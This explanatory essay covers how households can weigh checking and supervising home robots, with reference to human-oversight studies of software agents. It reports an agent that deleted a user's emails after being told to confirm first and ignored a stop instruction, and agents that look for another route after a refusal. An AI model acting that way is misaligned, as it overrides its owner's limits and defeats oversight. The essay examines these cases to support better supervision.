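A check is worth making when the average loss it prevents, p × d × L, is greater than c, the time or money the check takes. Here p is the chance that the robot fails on a given run, d is the chance that the check prevents the harm if the robot does fail, and L is the loss when nothing prevents the harm. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of somebody's time.

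The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Task and check | p | d | L (minutes) | Saved per check (minutes) | c (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels: stay and watch | 10% | 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | 15 | No |
| Handing out medicine: compare the tablets with the prescription | 1% | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Cooking: look whether the hob is still on | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.5 | Yes |

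A badly folded towel takes two minutes to refold. The figure of 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) for a wrong dose is meant as an average, since most wrong doses do little harm but a few put someone in hospital. A hob left on usually wastes only energy. But if it starts a fire one time in 100, and the family loses a million minutes (nearly two years) to each fire, the average loss is 10,000 minutes.

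The robot is worst at folding towels, but nobody needs to watch it do this because a badly folded towel does no harm. It leaves the hob on after only one meal in 1,000, but the hob is worth checking after every meal because leaving it on could start a fire.

The kind of check matters as well. A six-second glance at the finished pile of towels would be just about worth the time. Looking at the hob on the way to bed, four hours after dinner, may be too late to prevent anything. If someone at work can see the hob through the robot's camera but can't turn it off, d is zero.

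A household that trusts its robot equally with every job will spend too much time checking towels or too little checking medicine. Suppose the robot's app has one switch for everything, "supervised" or "unsupervised", and that on a normal day the robot folds one load of towels, does three medicine rounds and cooks one meal. Supervising all of it takes 18.5 minutes. Supervising none of it leads to an average of about 39 minutes a day in losses that checks would have prevented. Checking only the medicine and the hob takes 3.5 minutes and leaves 0.2 minutes of preventable loss. Checking a random half of all jobs would be worse than supervising everything, with checks and losses adding up to about 29 minutes a day.

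The rule has limits. Minutes are a crude measure of a burn or an overdose, and the person who saves time by not checking may not be the one who gets hurt. A family that could not recover from a fire should also enter a larger loss than the average, because the average understates what the fire would do to them. Besides preventing harm, early checks show the owner what p is, which is a reason to check a new robot more often than the rule requires.

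### What months of good runs can prove

If a robot fails with probability p on each run, its owner has to infer p from the robot's record. The chance that the robot gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and treat 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure.

If a robot does three medicine rounds a day for two months and gets all 180 right, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.7%. The actual rate may be far lower, but a robot that gets one round in 60 wrong would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing the same record, so the family can't rule out that theirs fails that often.

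With the illustrative numbers, checking the tablets is no longer worth the minute it takes once the robot's failure rate drops below 0.1%. To show that the rate is that low, the family needs to see 3,000 rounds without a mistake, which takes nearly three years at three rounds a day. If the robot makes one mistake along the way, they need about 4,700 rounds, which takes more than four years.

For the hob, the rate would have to be below one in 18,000. Proving that would take almost 150 years at one cooked meal a day so, as with the pan of hot oil, no amount of experience in one home would justify not looking.

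Even these figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If the family misses half of them, 180 apparently good rounds are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.3%. Rounds that nobody checks shouldn't count towards n at all. The rounds also have to be alike. Watching a robot put the same four tablets in the same box for two months tells a family very little about how well it would measure out a liquid, which takes different skills.

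A software update weakens the evidence further. If an owner counts each round under the old software as a tenth of a round, her 3,000 rounds shrink to 300, the upper limit rises back to 1%, and checking is worthwhile again. With monthly updates, each version runs for only about 90 rounds, so the upper limit is 3.3%.

Once the robot's record is long enough, she could check only one round in ten, but she would notice new problems later. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, she would see a mistake after about a week on average if she checked every round, but only after more than two months if she checked one in ten. It makes sense to check every round for the first three weeks after an update, because 60 correct rounds are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate.

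### Why people stop looking

A household can sensibly watch a robot somewhat less as it improves, because each check is less likely to catch a mistake. But people also get worse at checking as mistakes become rarer. A carer whose robot gets one medicine round in ten wrong will find a mistake every three or four days. If the robot improves to one in 1,000, she will find one about every 11 months, and by then she may be glancing at the box without reading the labels.

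People who trust an automated system may monitor it too little, which researchers call automation complacency. In a 2010 review of experiments, psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in both experts and beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. People in a kitchen at breakfast time also have many tasks competing for their attention.

There are no long studies of general-purpose home robots, so the closest large-scale data come from software agents, AI programs that edit files, run commands or send messages on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which asks for permission before it acts. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked only 13.6% of these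 commands overall, about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

The medicine check saves 3.4 minutes with a d of 0.17, but only one minute with a d of 0.05, which is as long as the check takes. A carer could do it every day and get almost no protection from it.

The testers were not protecting anything of their own, however, and a woman giving tablets to her husband would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was replacing human approval with an automated check as the default, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of the requests they see, but most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

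An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

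This is plausible and would be good news for robot owners, but the figures could also have less encouraging explanations. People who stop approving each step in advance can no longer refuse a bad one and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if they paid no more attention than before. People with hundreds of sessions are also the ones who kept using the product, much like the last seven owners of the Dutch rabbit robot. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

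A household that approves more of a robot's requests does not necessarily trust it more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work in software described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Their approvals may have reflected habit or tiredness.

Letting an agent run and interrupting it when necessary suits software, where people can often undo a mistake. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it examined on its service for outside developers were irreversible. In a home, someone in the next room may have only a second to stop a robot from tipping a pan. A household can interrupt a slow mistake, such as vacuuming the wrong room, but if a task could go wrong quickly, it has to decide whether to allow the task before the robot starts.

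*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep people alert, such as moving them between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. Two adults could do the medicine check on alternate weeks, and do it by hand on Sundays. Taking turns doesn't help someone who lives alone. Makers could also borrow the design of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally send owners a fake request to do something clearly unsafe, such as putting a pet in the tumble dryer. The robot would never act on the request, and the owner would learn how carefully she reads.

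### Permissions by task

The checking rule leads to a separate permission for each task. An owner might set towels to "allow", medicine to "ask" and the hob to "never" when nobody is home.

In practice, people find it hard to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, another left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules about spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and reading private information.

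People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested activity, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and they often said yes when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group.

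Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why people who saw fewer requests approved more of the bad ones. They may have felt that their rules were protecting them. The participants also had no money or email of their own at stake. Still, the result suggests that a list of permissions protects a household only where the household has chosen "allow" or "never", and that setting every chore to "ask" leaves the same problem as having no list.

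A household also needs a way to enforce the limits it sets, because a robot may not follow instructions. Locking the medicine cabinet, for example, is safer than telling the robot not to open it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox and carry on when she told it to stop.

A robot may also obey a refusal but defeat its purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies them permission, even if the user objected to the whole idea and not just the method. If an owner refuses to let her robot use bleach on a silk rug because she wants no harsh chemicals on it, the robot might still try oven cleaner.

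Harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A household might separately permit a robot to hang tea towels over the cooker and to heat soup. Each seems harmless alone, but together they could start a fire. A rule about consequences, such as "nothing that burns near a hot ring", would cover this case, but the robot would have to recognise that the rule applied.

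Households could widen a robot's permissions in stages. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández (2025), in *Fostering Robots*, propose that families host robots that start in a single room with soft obstacles, move on to several rooms, and only then do small projects with tools, passing a safety test before each step. They haven't tried this. As with any staged plan, a robot can do well at an early stage without showing much about how it will handle a later one, such as using a knife.

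### Approval before acts that can't be undone

People get worn out if a robot asks permission for everything, so it could ask only before it does something irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent for web browsing and computer files that works roughly this way. It asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but not before an ordinary web search. It also asks when it's unsure whether an action could do harm.

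The rule is harder to apply to housework, where many actions, such as cracking an egg, are irreversible in some small way. If a robot made 500 separate movements or decisions a day and 0.8% were irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate for software, it would ask four times a day, which most people could tolerate. At 10% it would ask 50 times, and after 50 requests Anthropic's testers were missing almost every dangerous command. A better threshold would combine irreversibility with the size of the loss, so that the robot asked before putting a wool jumper in the dryer but not before cracking an egg.

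If a robot asks for approval too often, the household can end up letting it act without oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and people's files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A home robot should ask whether it may put the grey jumper in the dryer at 60 degrees, rather than "Continue with step 14?"

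It may also be better for a robot to ask for approval of a whole plan than of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for single actions. This gap suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't prove that they would catch a dangerous one, because they may reject plans when they simply prefer a different approach. A cooking robot could show one request before dinner that names the dish, the ring it will use and when it will turn the hob off.

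People may want to approve some of a robot's acts for reasons other than the risk of permanent harm. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before moving or closing a drawer, because they didn't want to be surprised or hurt. They welcomed unprompted help with routine tasks, including medication. Acting unprompted is reasonable for a robot that gives reminders, since a wrong reminder does little harm, but it would be risky for one that chooses the tablets.

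### Near-misses and human help

Serious accidents are too rare to learn from quickly, but near-misses are more common. If a robot carried ten glasses a day, dropped one in 1,000 and briefly lost its grip on one in 50, its owner would see a broken glass about every three months. If the robot also reported each slip, she would hear of one about every five days, and she could notice within weeks if an update doubled the rate of slips.

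A robot can report only the near-misses its sensors detect. It might record every time a glass slips but never record that it misread a label. Honest reporting could also put buyers off, because a robot that lists its near-misses looks clumsier than one that doesn't. Unless an independent body defines what counts as a near-miss, makers will have a reason to define it narrowly.

The report should also include every time a person helped, whether the owner freed the robot from a rug or a remote operator took over its arms. But an operator's log shows when the family was at home and what they were doing, which raises a privacy problem.

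Reports can become as tiresome as approval requests. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that care staff may switch off even a capable system if its alerts add to their workload, and recommend that evaluations count false alarms per day and measure the time it takes to recover from a fault. A weekly summary is probably enough for dropped cups, but the robot should send a message immediately if it gives someone the wrong tablet.

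### Planned fallbacks

A fallback is what happens when the robot fails, loses its connection or gets no answer from its owner. A good one reduces the harm without needing anyone's attention. If a separate timer cuts the power to the hob and works 99 times in 100, the average time saved by checking the hob drops from nine minutes to less than a tenth of a minute, well below the half-minute a check takes. The family can then stop checking, which experience alone would not have justified within their lifetimes.

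This works only if the timer doesn't fail for the same reason as the robot. If the timer runs on the robot's own software, one faulty update could break both.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a care system keep its core functions running when the internet goes down and clearly show which services are delayed or unavailable. A medicine robot, for example, might keep giving reminders during an outage, with both the patient and a daughter across town aware that its alerts to her have stopped.

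Stopping isn't always safe when a robot is in trouble, though people often assume it should stop. A robot that freezes in a doorway can trap someone who uses a walking frame, and one that freezes while holding a full pan still has to put it down somewhere. Fallbacks are also rarely used, so a household may never find out that the emergency call goes to an old telephone number unless it tests the call, for example when the clocks change.

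A robot can ask the household to make some decisions before anything goes wrong. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Asking prevents mistakes that the robot has some reason to expect, but not those it makes with confidence, such as taking one white tablet for another.

### Failure records from many homes

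If 1,000 families pooled their records, they would cover 3,000 medicine rounds in a day, which takes one family nearly three years. They could collect the 54,000 meals needed for the hob in under two months. Pooling is therefore the only practical way for households to get good evidence about rare failures, and it's quick enough to test a new version of the software before most owners install it.

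An average over many homes may not apply to a particular one. If the robot fails on 0.05% of rounds in 99 homes out of 100 but on 5% in the remaining home, perhaps because its kitchen is dark, the pooled rate is still only about 0.1%, which would badly mislead the family in that home. They could find out fairly quickly by checking every round for the first three weeks, since a robot with a 5% failure rate would probably make a mistake in that time. Pooled data is still needed to measure failures that are too rare for any one family to measure.

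Privacy is a more serious objection, especially after contractors leaked pictures from iRobot's test vacuums. The robot could report failures without sending pictures, by sending only the task, the software version, whether a person helped and whether the run succeeded. Even that would reveal that someone in the house takes medicine three times a day. Engineers would also want video to find out why the robot failed. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández suggest testing the software that removes faces from such video by putting fake faces in front of the camera and measuring how many it misses. An owner should be able to share failure counts without video.

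A robot's maker would normally hold the data on how often it fails, and the maker benefits if the failure rates look low. Buyers would have more reason to trust rates published by an outside body, broken down by task and version, with the number of runs behind each.

### What the law requires

No EU rule sets how often a household should check its robot. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its duties on makers, sellers and professional users, not on people who use a robot privately at home. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also mentions people's tendency to rely on such systems too much.

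In July 2026, the European Union postponed those duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Under the same changes, the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer bind makers of machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, including rules on human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers may then have to collect some of the failure data that households now lack.

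The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP. EUROGIP adds that the effect of the AI requirements will depend on the Commission's text, which doesn't exist yet.

It's unclear how these rules will apply to a home robot. The Machinery Regulation leaves out some household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so a maker first has to establish which law applies to its robot. The AI requirements concern systems that affect safety. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency generally falls outside this group unless its failure would endanger people or property. This distinction is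 easy to apply to a vacuum with a separate collision sensor, but much harder to apply to a humanoid that uses one AI model both to fold towels and to carry a pan.

The main international safety standard for these machines is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which covers personal care robots. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will extend it to service robots in homes and businesses, but in mid-2026 it was still a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers physical contact between robots and people and the reliability of safety functions, but not medical or industrial robots. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and limits on contact force don't prevent other errors, such as handing someone the wrong tablet.
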